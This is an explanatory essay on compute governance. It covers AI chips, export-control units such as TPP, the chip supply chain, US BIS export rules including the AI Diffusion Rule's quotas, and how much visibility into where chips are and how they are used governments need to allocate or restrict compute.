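# Visibility as a prerequisite for allocating and restricting AI compute

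## AI chips, how they are sold and how governments restrict them

Compute governance is the attempt to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI) through computing power (compute). Governments already do some of this by subsidizing chip factories, giving academics time on public supercomputers, and forbidding companies to sell the best processors to rival countries. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that governments can use compute to gain visibility into AI, to allocate it, and to enforce rules about it. Many proposals also assume that a government must know where the chips are and who is using them before it can allocate or restrict them. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what the chips are, who sells them to whom, and what the law already requires sellers to find out.

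### What the chips do

An AI chip is a high-end data-center processor suited to training and running AI models. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images on screens, and AI researchers began using them around 2010 to 2012. Graphics and AI both consist mainly of doing the same simple arithmetic many times in parallel. The American company Nvidia dominates the market, and its H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and Huawei in China sells a line called Ascend.

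Training a model means running data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its outputs. This work is measured in operations, each a single addition or multiplication. According to Sastry and colleagues, the number of operations used to train notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months and grew 350 million-fold in thirteen years. Chip performance per dollar took two years or more to double, so developers made up the difference by spending more to buy more chips.

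Developers need thousands of chips to train the largest AI models. At its theoretical peak, an H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. At that rate, one H100 would need about 1,600 years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which a 2023 US executive order (which President Trump revoked in January 2025) required developers to notify the government. Twenty thousand H100s would need about a month, and longer in practice, since no cluster runs at its peak for long. The chips also have to exchange results constantly, so developers usually put them in one place and connect them with fast networking. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Systems of more than 10,000 chips were rare in 2019, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025); by 2024 Colossus, the cluster of Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000.

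Running one copy of a finished model, which is called inference, may take only a few dozen chips. But serving millions of people takes many copies, and Sastry and colleagues think most AI compute goes to inference. They acknowledge that controlling chips works less well for small deployments than for large training runs.

### Units of compute

Chip counts are misleading when some models are several times faster than others. In *AI Chip Sales*, the research organization Epoch AI therefore converts mixed stocks into H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides each model's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e.

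US export rules use another unit, total processing performance (TPP). The agency that administers those rules is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, and its definition appears in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A chip's TPP is 2 × MacTOPS × the length in bits of the numbers it processes. MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate, in trillions per second, of multiplying two numbers and adding a third. The industry counts that step as two operations, hence the factor of 2, so TPP is in effect the rate on the data sheet multiplied by the bit length. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 600 × 8 = 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The main threshold for a single chip is a TPP of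 4,800.

The H100, at about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the threshold of 4,800. Limits on whole data centers can also be converted into numbers of chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a November 2026 rule that applies to certain data centers above 12,000,000 TPP. That limit is equivalent to 2,500 chips that only just reach the threshold, or about 760 H100s (760 H100e).

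Both units measure chips' theoretical performance and leave out memory and the speed of the links between chips. Epoch AI calls its measure an imperfect proxy, but it is good enough for order-of-magnitude estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the total sold by the large vendors by January 2026 at more than 15 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity sold each quarter has been doubling every nine months.

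### From the designer to the cloud customer

The designer of an AI chip usually owns no factory and sends the design to a foundry. TSMC of Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. The foundry knows who ordered the chips, what the design looks like and how many it made, but it has little commercial reason to find out who will end up using them.

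The US government gets some information about who is ordering advanced chips by requiring foundries to collect it. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) due diligence rule, a foundry that wants to ship an advanced logic chip must presume that it is a controlled data-center chip. The foundry can overcome the presumption if an approved or authorized designer attests to the chip's performance, or if the foundry itself or an approved packaging firm attests that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Authorized designers must also supply information that the foundry passes on to BIS. The November 2026 rule narrowed these options for designers that are neither approved nor authorized, depending on where they or their parent companies are based.

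Many finished chips go next to distributors or to companies that build servers around them, such as Foxconn, Dell and Supermicro. Nvidia counts these as direct customers, along with the cloud companies and AI developers that buy from it without a middleman. When a direct customer resells the chips, Nvidia has a contract with that customer but can only make an informed guess about the final buyer. About a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in its last financial year came from customers with headquarters in Taiwan, and the company estimates that 76% of the data-center part of this was for end customers in the United States and Europe. As Epoch AI points out, Nvidia tells investors that it estimates revenue from indirect customers using purchase orders, product specifications, internal sales data and other sources.

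Outsiders have less information. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026) presented a public attempt to estimate who owns AI chips. Epoch attributes over 55% of Nvidia's recent data-center revenue to five companies: Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle. It also tracks some other large buyers, but it puts much of the remainder in an "Other" category, for which it has no comprehensive breakdown. Nvidia's sales figures also don't show when chips come into use, because Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its direct customer, often a server maker, and weeks or months can pass before the chips are running in a data center.

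A server maker or distributor has an invoice and a delivery address for its own customer. If that customer resells the machines, it knows who bought them, but the companies further up the supply chain may not. Smugglers can divert chips during these later sales. Sastry and colleagues suggested an international chip registry, to which producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer, but in 2024 this was an idea to explore and nobody had built one.

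The data center operator is the last holder of the chip, but the user is often someone else, because most AI developers rent. Outside China they rent mainly from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the largest of the cloud companies known as hyperscalers. According to *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024), an operator can see the number and type of chips a customer uses, when they are busy, and how much internet traffic passes through the cluster. The operator needs some of this information for billing, which is commonly by the chip-hour. It does not ordinarily see what the customer is computing, but it can make inferences. For example, a cluster that serves users constantly exchanges traffic with the internet, whereas a training cluster typically reads data stored nearby.

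Only a few companies make AI chips, but many use them. A government could therefore learn roughly how many chips exist by asking a handful of firms. To learn where each chip is, it would have to ask far more firms, some of which would have reasons not to answer.

### Export licences and four kinds of control

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) list items and require licences to export them from the United States, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country. The coverage of re-exports and foreign transfers matters for chips because most are first shipped from outside the United States.

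Governments also learn about chip sales from licence applications. Under US regulations as they stood in August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required applicants for AI chips to attach a purchase order and state the total TPP, and it generally limited the licence to the quantity on that order. BIS reviews some applications under a "presumption of denial", which means it refuses them unless the applicant can show good reason otherwise, and others under "case-by-case review", which carries no such presumption. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The conditions included adequate security procedures at the recipient and independent testing of the chips in the United States. When a sale needs no licence, BIS receives no application and may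 not learn about the sale unless it has another source of information.

Export licences can be required for different reasons. An exporter shipping H100s to a buyer in Germany, for example, is shipping a product on the control list, because the chip's total processing performance (TPP) exceeds 4,800. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 can also be on the list if its silicon area is small enough relative to its performance. This control depends on the product, so the exporter can check the chip's data sheet to see whether it applies.

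BIS does not require a licence for exports to Germany. It requires one for China as part of Country Group D:5, a group of countries under a US arms embargo. Since November 2026 it has also required one for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that chips would be sent on to China. According to Morrison Foerster, buyers in those five countries can be exempt if they are headquartered in the US, but the exporter must report the sale. Exporters need to know where chips are going to apply controls based on destination, and enforcing those controls also requires knowing whether the chips stay there.

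An exporter needs a licence to sell controlled AI chips to a German company if that company is a subsidiary of a Chinese one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) confirmed in guidance to exporters that this end-user control covers any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in a D:5 country or Macau. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, traces the requirement to November 2023 and stresses that the recipient's physical location makes no difference. BIS can also name individual end users on its Entity List. It listed two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, thirteen entities in all, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that foundries now need a licence to supply them. To apply these controls, someone has to check who owns the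 company named on the order.

Finally, suppose the buyer is a German cloud company with no Chinese owner that plans to rent out the chips. The November 2026 rule requires a licence if the exporter has "knowledge" that the data center will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in China. BIS presented this end-use control, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), as a way to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment. The control depends on what the buyer will do after the sale, which no document at the time of sale can fully establish.

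Actual rules combine these controls. The first US chip controls against China, in October 2022, included both new product categories and end-use restrictions (Federal Register, 2023). But exporters and the government need to know far more to apply a restriction that depends on a customer's future clients than to apply a limit on a specification listed in a chip's data sheet.

### Three capacities and four properties

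The terms visibility, allocation and enforcement come from a paper by Sastry and colleagues. Its nineteen authors included several people then at OpenAI and others at universities and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford. Readers might suspect them of favouring the interests of AI developers, a suspicion that Heim, Anderljung and colleagues called "healthy" in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*. Sastry and colleagues prescribed no particular policy, and they disagreed about which of the measures in their paper, if any, would be desirable.

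Visibility here means the ability to understand who develops, deploys and uses AI, and how. Reports from cloud companies on large training runs would increase visibility. Allocation is the ability to change which people and projects have AI capabilities, for instance by subsidizing compute for researchers. Enforcement is the ability to respond when somebody breaks a rule or norm. The proposed enforcement methods are mostly speculative, such as chips that can connect to only a limited number of other chips, or a training run that cannot start until several parties consent.

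They argue that compute can support all this because it has four properties that the other ingredients of AI lack. They rate compute high on all four, and data, algorithms and human talent no higher than medium on any.

A large cluster of AI chips is detectable because it fills an industrial building and draws as much power as tens of thousands of homes. A crate of chips has neither of these features. Even a cluster can escape notice, since an owner could hide it underground or inside another industrial site. Most large data centers also hold ordinary hardware, so a satellite image of a building may not reveal whether there are AI chips inside.

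Compute is also *excludable*. Whoever has the chip can disconnect everyone else, and two users cannot use the same computing power at the same time. Algorithms are different, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. The power to exclude belongs first to the holder of the chip, so a government has to act through that holder or before the chip is sold.

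The paper calls computing power *quantifiable*, claiming that it "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". This is plainly true of a known chip, as the TPP formula shows, but much less true of the world's stock of chips. Most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals for sales span a factor of about two, and those estimates cover only how many chips vendors sold, not where the chips went.

The last property is a *concentrated supply chain*. ASML and TSMC are the clearest examples, and the paper put Nvidia's share of the data-center GPU market at over 90%. That figure excludes chips that are not GPUs, such as Google's TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, Google's design partner, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026.

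Sastry and colleagues say that they arrived at the three capacities, visibility, allocation and enforcement, by trial and error while sorting policy ideas, and that the categories overlap. For example, they treat export controls as a form of allocation, "negative redistribution", while Heim and colleagues mention them when explaining enforcement. Withholding compute from somebody who has broken a rule is both allocation and enforcement. Sastry and colleagues write that visibility can help a regulator see whether an allocation has had the intended effect and where enforcement might be warranted.

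## What it means to say that visibility comes first

Sastry and colleagues write in one place that visibility can help a regulator, and in another make the stronger claim that legal penalties are "only possible if the legal system knows that the violation occurred". Others treat visibility more plainly as a condition. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a guide for US policymakers, Avellar writes that enforcing export controls "requires the ability to verify compliance". Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to the research organization RAND, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast on a January 2025 chip rule, that the US government needs "full-time visibility" of where chips are going, unless it governs them through on-chip mechanisms. The Heritage Foundation complains in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) that Americans make the most important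 chips in the world and have "no idea where they go".

These writers differ over what a government needs to know, and also over what would go wrong if it didn't know it.

### Five facts about a chip

A government might want to know how many chips exist, where they are, who owns them, who uses them, and what they compute. Knowing one of these often reveals little about the next. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. But Epoch has placed only 15% of the chips in particular facilities. Epoch was looking for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so a government with access to building permits and electricity records could probably place more.

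Knowing where a chip is and who owns it doesn't show what it is being used for either, since most developers rent, and even the cloud company can usually only infer what a customer is running. Researchers are working on ways to find out. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured the electric current flowing into a GPU for 23.4 hours while it sat idle, trained models or ran them. He fitted a statistical model to the permitted work only (idling and inference) and had it flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, even when he disguised the training in five different ways. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If every chip in a cluster of 1,000 set off false alarms at that rate, inspectors would have more than a hundred an hour to investigate. They would also have to find each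 chip before they could put a sensor on its power supply.

A government can also know each fact more or less well. It may know which country a chip is in or which rack, and it may know this for nearly all chips or for a tenth of them. The information may also arrive too late. Congress was still negotiating a bill in November 2026 that would let the Commerce Department choose "periodic" inspections to check for smuggled chips. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a self-described amateur, Rehman (2026) objects that owners who know when the inspectors are coming can move the chips first.

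Who holds the information also matters. Avellar divides export checks into location, user and use, and notes that BIS, the exporter or an independent auditor could do each. No system for accrediting such auditors exists yet. An exporter's records give the government visibility only if officials can obtain them in time to act.

### Three meanings of "prerequisite"

Governments can make rules about compute without visibility, so it is not a prerequisite in the sense that no rule can exist without it. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since October 2022, yet in 2024 Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, knew of no central tracking of the millions of existing AI chips. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists tracking among the things governments "may wish" to do, and export controls and subsidies among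 the things they already do. A rule can also produce visibility. The 2023 US executive order told companies with very large clusters to report the clusters' locations and computing power, and the government could issue it without having already found the clusters.

A more plausible meaning is that no rule can *work well* without visibility. The remark by Sastry and colleagues about penalties fits this reading and is hard to deny, since a court can't fine a company for something nobody has noticed. But the court only needs to know about the violation, which an employee might report or a customs officer might discover by opening a crate, without a list of the world's chips. Rules can also work without punishment. When a manufacturer turns down an order because the law forbids it, nobody has to detect anything.

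The claim may also be that no *narrow* rule can work without visibility. A government that wants to stop a few dangerous training runs and leave everybody else alone has to be able to pick out those runs. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, a 2026 paper on recognizing training from the readings chips report about themselves, makes the claim in this form, calling workload monitoring "an essential ingredient" of minimally invasive regulation.

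The different meanings are easy to confuse because almost everyone in the debate accepts some version of the claim. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues against tracking chips on the grounds that smugglers could evade it and honest companies would bear the cost. Yet it also holds that meaningful enforcement depends on visibility into supply chains. Its disagreement with the Heritage Foundation is over which facts are worth collecting.

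### The argument, premise by premise

The general argument for putting visibility first goes roughly like this:

1. To steer or restrict compute is to treat some chips, owners or uses differently from others.
2. Whoever applies such a rule must be able to tell the cases apart.
3. Telling them apart requires knowing where the chips are and who trains what on them.

Therefore, a government that wants to steer or restrict compute must first know where the chips are and who trains what on them.

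Uniform measures are an exception to premise 1. Sastry and colleagues discuss a legal limit on how many AI chips anyone may produce in a year. This would slow the growth of compute for everyone without the government choosing who gets chips, although higher prices would exclude some buyers. Officials would need to define what counts as an AI chip and monitor the factories closely. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could halt production entirely if they had to, because it depends on only a handful of chip factories, packaging plants, memory makers and lithography suppliers.

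The quota also burdens harmless buyers, most of all those who can already barely afford compute. Sastry and colleagues also consider a "compute reserve", in which governments buy most or all of the leading chips and release them gradually. If the reserve sells to anyone, its managers don't need to know anything about the buyers. If they want to turn away unvetted buyers, as the paper suggests they could, they have to vet them, and premise 1 applies again.

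Premise 2 is true, but someone outside the government can tell the cases apart. An exporter who refuses an order from Shanghai has applied the ban on sales to China, and BIS may never hear about the order. But customers lie, and foundries had great difficulty detecting when they misstated the performance of their chip designs, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. BIS decided to stop relying on the customers' word alone and to seek direct visibility. So a government can let companies tell the cases apart as long as it trusts them and their customers, or has a way to check.

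Engineers might also build the sorting into the chip, for example with the speculative cap on connections to other chips. The cap would apply wherever the chip went and whoever owned it, though a government relying on it would still want to know that nobody had removed it.

Premise 3 is the weakest, because less detailed information is often enough. The version of the Chip Security Act that Rehman quotes would require a way to verify whether a chip has been "illegally diverted to destinations of concern", which is a yes-or-no question. The owner of a chip in Munich could answer it convincingly without revealing which building the chip is in or what model it is training.

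Scher and Thiergart call knowing where compute is "often a necessary step" to verifying other things about it, and they think secure mechanisms on chips might one day let governments regulate chips without locating them. Ruling out secret development of dangerous AI takes far more knowledge. Governments could be confident that nobody was doing this, they write, if they had accounted for nearly all AI chips and verified that those chips were doing something else. Anyone who wants that assurance has good reason to accept something like premise 3, but most rules about compute aim at much less.

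### One thousand chips under three rules

Suppose a company wants 1,000 H100s, and a government could restrict it in three ways. The government could ban anyone from making the chips, ban the chips from entering country X, or let the company have them anywhere but forbid it to use them in a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. Whichever rule it chooses, the government has to apply it, detect and prove breaches, and judge whether the rule is achieving anything.

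| What someone must know in order to | Nobody may make the chips | None may enter country X | None may join a training run above 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the rule | Which plants can make them | The destination of each order | The total size of each run, including its chips at other sites |
| Detect a breach | What those plants are producing | That at least one chip is in X | What every large enough combination of chips is computing |
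| Prove a breach | That a plant made the chips after the ban | Which sale the chip came from and who sent it on | That the operations belonged to a single run, and whose it was |
| Judge whether the rule works | How much compute developers have, and what they do with older or weaker chips | How many chips reach X, and how much compute its companies rent abroad | How many large runs still take place, and whether smaller ones have become as dangerous |

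The production ban doesn't require the government to know that the company exists. Officials deal with the chipmakers, and if they suspect secret production they can look for undeclared purchases of manufacturing materials.

Under the country ban, the seller checks the delivery address and refuses the order if it is in X. If the company gives a false address and ships the chips on to X, finding a single chip there is enough to show that somebody has broken the rule. To find out who, investigators have to trace the chip back through the resellers. They also can't tell from one chip whether the other 999 are in X, which matters a great deal for judging the ban but very little for prosecuting the smuggler.

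The limit on training is different because compliance depends on all the chips used in a run. At the theoretical peak speed of an H100, 1,000 of them would need about 19 months to perform 10²⁶ operations. If the company links them to 19,000 more, the same run takes a month. An inspector could examine the 1,000 chips, know who owns them and see that they are training a model, and still not know whether the company was breaking the rule. This is why Koopmanschap and Barten say that an agreement with a compute threshold has to cover all combinations of chips above the threshold. The other chips needn't be in the same building. Scher and Thiergart worry that sites with around 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together.

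Small gaps in visibility also add up. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 14 million chip-hours on H100s at peak speed. A cluster of 1,000 H100s provides 720,000 chip-hours in a month, or about 5% of that. One unmonitored cluster of this size is not a great problem for the rule, but twenty are enough for a violation. They would be hard to find by satellite, since each cluster's chips draw little more than a megawatt, and Koopmanschap and Barten put the threshold for reliable satellite detection of data centers at about ten megawatts.

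On the other hand, the company knows how large its training run is, so if it is honest, it can obey the limit without the government knowing anything. The heavy demands for information arise because some companies would cheat and because everyone else needs assurance that companies are complying.

The last row of the table requires a lot of knowledge for all three rules. Even the production ban, which takes little knowledge to apply, might be useless if developers found ways to do as much with the chips they already had. To find out whether they had, a government would need information about AI development itself, which factory records wouldn't contain.

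### Finer rules need more knowledge

The general argument therefore fails, but a weaker claim still holds. The more finely a rule distinguishes between people and between uses, the more somebody has to know to make it work. The claim is limited to people and uses because other distinctions can take little knowledge to apply. US export rules, for example, distinguish very finely between chip designs, and an exporter can apply those distinctions by reading a data sheet.

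US policy has followed this pattern. Under the presumption of denial for China, officials had little need to distinguish between Chinese buyers. When the US moved some chips to case-by-case review in January 2026, it added requirements to screen buyers and their customers and to obtain certifications, as Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* explains. The January 2025 rule that Goodrich was discussing, which the government later rescinded, similarly set stricter requirements for larger-scale access in the middle group of countries. Exporters only had to notify BIS of small orders, up to about 1,700 H100e. Companies that wanted standing permission to build large data centers had to account for their chips twice a year and accept inspections.

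Conversely, a government that lacks knowledge can compensate by restricting more broadly. Sastry and colleagues say that export controls target whole countries and organizations "by necessity", because governments can't reliably monitor how chips are exported. They add that such controls also block harmless science. The think tank CNAS (2024) warned that without export controls, preventing malicious uses of AI "could require an intrusive surveillance regime". On this view, governments are partly choosing not to know about users, and that choice has some merit.

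The cost of breadth is what people have in mind when they call these policies blunt. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, call compute governance "a blunt instrument" and give the restrictions on selling a broad range of high-end chips to China as their example. They would like policymakers to restrict only the chips and clusters that matter most for the AI systems they are worried about. Sastry and colleagues call allocation "a blunt tool" because it depends on knowing in advance who will do good or harm with compute. Lennart Heim said the same of export controls on ChinaTalk, for the reason that chips keep improving and a fixed threshold catches more of them every year. (Heim is also an author of both papers, so these are not three independent opinions.)

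Restrictions on compute can be blunt in different ways, which need different remedies. Reuel and colleagues want better technical definitions of the hardware that matters, which would require research on chips but no surveillance of their owners. Definitions can also be too narrow. Nvidia's A800 complied with the October 2022 controls but was still capable of complex AI work, and it sold very well in China until the US government tightened the rules a year later. Even a perfect definition of a chip cannot distinguish a harmless user from a dangerous one with the same hardware. To do that, Reuel and colleagues suggest classifying workloads, perhaps using data that cloud companies already collect. They consider this an unsolved problem, partly because customers could split their work between several accounts or providers.

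The best reply in defense of the stronger thesis is that evasion turns coarse rules into fine ones. An exporter can comply with a ban on sending chips to one country by checking addresses, but only until smugglers start giving addresses in other countries. The exporter then has to decide whether a buyer in Malaysia is a real cloud company or a front, and has to do the same for buyers everywhere else. BIS could try to check the data centers instead, but Goodrich compared doing that without a baseline of where the chips are to finding a needle in a haystack. A Chinese company also doesn't need to smuggle chips if it can rent the same ones in Malaysia. If the government wants to keep computing power from particular users, it will eventually have to find out who they are.

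This reply is right about the direction in which evasion pushes a government, but it doesn't show how far the government has to go. BIS can respond to smuggling through Malaysia by learning more about Malaysian buyers, or by requiring licences for Malaysia too, which it did in November 2026. That broadened the rule, though the licence applications will also give BIS a lot of information. The government can also tolerate some smuggling. Avellar, who thinks enforcement requires verification, still says that a check is worth having if it makes evasion more costly, even if not impossible.

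How much evasion is tolerable depends on the rule's purpose. If the purpose is to limit a rival's total computing power, stopping most of the chips mostly achieves it, and a ban can be useful even with large gaps in what the government knows. If a single hidden project could cause a catastrophe, the stronger thesis is much closer to the truth, however simple the wording of the rule. Even then, how many chips a government would have to watch is an open question. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want it to watch only as many as are needed to avoid the risk, but note that this could be a great many if someone can make an existing model dangerous with a little extra training.

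## Directing compute to chosen users

Sastry and colleagues use "allocation" to cover both giving compute to researchers and withholding it from rival countries. A government usually needs less information to give out compute than to withhold it, because people who want compute have a reason to come forward and answer questions, while people evading a ban have a reason to hide.

Governments can give compute to chosen users, for example by granting researchers time on a public supercomputer. They can also cap the amount a country or company may have, for instance at 50,000 chips, or limit shares, such as by letting a company keep no more than 7% of its chips in any one country. A government that gives compute only has to know about the compute it is giving. Enforcing a cap requires counting what each holder has, and enforcing a limit on shares also requires knowing the total.

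### Grants of computing time

Sastry and colleagues give as standard examples of allocation public spending on supercomputers and programs that share time on them, such as the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US program for researchers. One reason for such programs is that academics can't outbid large companies when chips are scarce. Applicants usually tell the managers of a shared machine what they want to do and how many chip-hours they need. The managers choose among the projects and give each one a balance of chip-hours, which the scheduling software draws down as jobs run. The managers therefore know exactly how much compute each project has received, and they need no information about chips anywhere else.

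Managers who allocate compute need to choose projects well. Sastry and colleagues suggest favouring technologies that reduce risks, such as AI for cyberdefense, and warn that poorly supervised grants in other sciences have paid for unjustifiably dangerous research. To avoid repeating this, managers would need to know something about what the projects are running, but only on machines the managers already control.

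A government has less control when it subsidizes compute on machines it doesn't own. Sastry and colleagues discuss reserving part of the world's existing capacity for users in the Global South at subsidized prices. They note that, as with any means-tested benefit, it would be hard to tell whether the compute was reaching the intended people. The government would depend on cloud companies to check who was claiming the discount, but it would only have to track the discounted compute.

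### When a grant frees chips for something else

A government can know that a recipient used every hour of a compute grant as promised and still not know whether the grant changed anything. Suppose a company uses 600 of its 1,000 H100s for medical research and 400 for advertising. The government lends it another 200 for medical research, and an auditor confirms that the company uses those 200 for nothing else.

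| | H100s on medical research | H100s on advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Before the grant | 600 | 400 |
| After, if the company moves none of its own chips | 800 | 400 |
| After, if it moves 200 of its own chips | 600 | 600 |

The auditor's report is the same in the last two rows, but in the last row the government has in effect added 200 chips to advertising. If the company moved only 150 of its own chips to advertising, medical research would gain 50, a quarter of what the government gave.

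This displacement is limited because a recipient can't move chips it doesn't have. If the grant is *G* chips and the recipient already had *W* chips on the favoured work, it can move at most the smaller of *G* and *W*. The company in the example could cancel out the whole grant. A university group with 20 H100s on medical research could move only those 20, so a grant of 200 would add at least 180. Rented chips also count towards *W*, because the group could cancel the rental and spend the money on something else.

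This is a practical argument, separate from fairness, for giving compute to people who have little of it. The government needs only good reason to think that a recipient has few chips compared with the grant, not an exact inventory of them.

The government would need to know how a large recipient was using its other chips. BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* (2024), a program for exports to approved foreign data centers, required some information of this kind. Operators had to report twice a year on the chips they had received, how they were using their compute, and who their customers were. But BIS approved specific data centers, and a company can shift work to another site.

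Even a complete record of all 1,200 chips wouldn't show whether the grant increased the computing used for medical research. The company might have been planning to buy 200 more chips for that research anyway, in which case the grant only saved it money. To find out, the government would have to compare recipients with similar applicants it had turned down. If it had more good applicants than grants, it could choose among them by lottery to make the comparison fair, but it would then have to collect information from applicants who had received nothing.

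### Country quotas in the AI Diffusion Rule

The most ambitious attempt to cap compute was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the AI Diffusion Rule), which BIS issued in January 2025. The rule divided the world into three groups (Gibson Dunn, *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access*, 2025). The United States and 18 close allies kept almost unrestricted access to AI chips. China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained largely cut off. All other countries were in a middle group, which included Israel, Singapore and several members of NATO and the European Union.

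Each country in the middle group received a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) puts this at roughly 50,000 H100s. BIS would apply a presumption of approval to licence applications until a country reached its quota, then refuse further applications. The United States could raise some countries' quotas, to at most double, if their governments gave it suitable assurances.

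To apply a country's quota, which it called the "permitted cumulative installed base", BIS planned to add up the TPP it had licensed for that country since the start of 2025. Despite the quota's name, this total would not measure the chips actually in the country, because it would leave out chips that had arrived earlier or been smuggled in and would still count chips that had broken. The quota was very easy to administer because BIS could calculate the total from its own records without knowing where any chip was.

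The exception for small orders made the country quota a much looser limit. These sales needed no licence, so BIS would not count them against the quota. A buyer could receive 26.9 million TPP a year this way, or about 1,700 H100s. Ten buyers who each used their full allowance for three years would bring in 807 million TPP, slightly more than the country's whole quota. Chips for approved data center companies were also outside the country quota. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a company in the middle group that obtained its own authorization would get its own allocation and stop using up the country's.

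The allowance for small orders was also a cap, and in one respect enforcing it required more information than enforcing the country quota. Gibson Dunn points out that the limit applied to each buyer, even if several exporters supplied it. An exporter that had sold a buyer 1,000 H100s could not tell from its own records whether another exporter had sold the same buyer 1,000 more. Someone had to combine the sales from all exporters. They also had to know who owned the buyers, to stop a company from collecting several allowances under different names.

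BIS required less information about buyers in allied countries. Exporters had to obtain a one-time certification in which each buyer promised, among other things, not to pass the chips on without permission. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), which gives the text of the rule, shows that exporters had to send the certification to BIS only if the buyer was receiving a total of 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

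### Shares of a company's chips

Companies from the United States and its close allies could apply for a "universal" authorization to build data centers in most of the world without a separate license for each shipment. BIS allowed a company with this authorization to put no more than 25% of its total AI computing power outside the United States and those allies, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. A US company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States.

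Shares don't limit absolute amounts. A company with a million H100e could have put 70,000 of them in one middle-group country, more than that country's entire quota, while a company with 100,000 could have put only 7,000 there. The shares were meant to keep most of each company's computing power in the United States and allied countries, however large the company became.

To check a share, BIS needed the company's total, which it couldn't get from its export files because a US company needs no export licence for chips it installs in the US. It therefore required approved companies to submit accounts for each facility every February and August. These had to cover chips the companies had bought, transferred or installed, chips awaiting installation, and chips they had lost, damaged, moved or resold.

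Unrecorded losses can hide a breach of the limit. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100e, of which 7,000 are in Malaysia, exactly at the 7% limit. It then scraps 20,000 in the United States but leaves them in its accounts. Malaysia's share is still 7% on paper, but the true share is 7,000 out of 80,000, or 8.75%. An inspector could count every chip in Malaysia correctly and still miss the breach, because the error is in the US count.

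A cap gives companies a reason to hide chips. A limit on the share of chips held abroad also gives them a reason to exaggerate how many they have at home, since every 100 chips falsely reported there would allow seven more in Malaysia. A regulator enforcing a share limit would therefore have to check that declared chips exist as well as look for undeclared ones.

*NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025), a US government notice to exporters, made each approved company responsible for staying within its geographic limits, so the companies were to do most of the counting. BIS could inspect a company's records and facilities and withdraw its authorization, and the company had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries under it. These rules gave BIS considerable visibility, but only into companies that had applied for an authorization and could lose it. A limit on a country's share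 of the world's AI chips would be far harder to apply, because no company or government knows the exact total.

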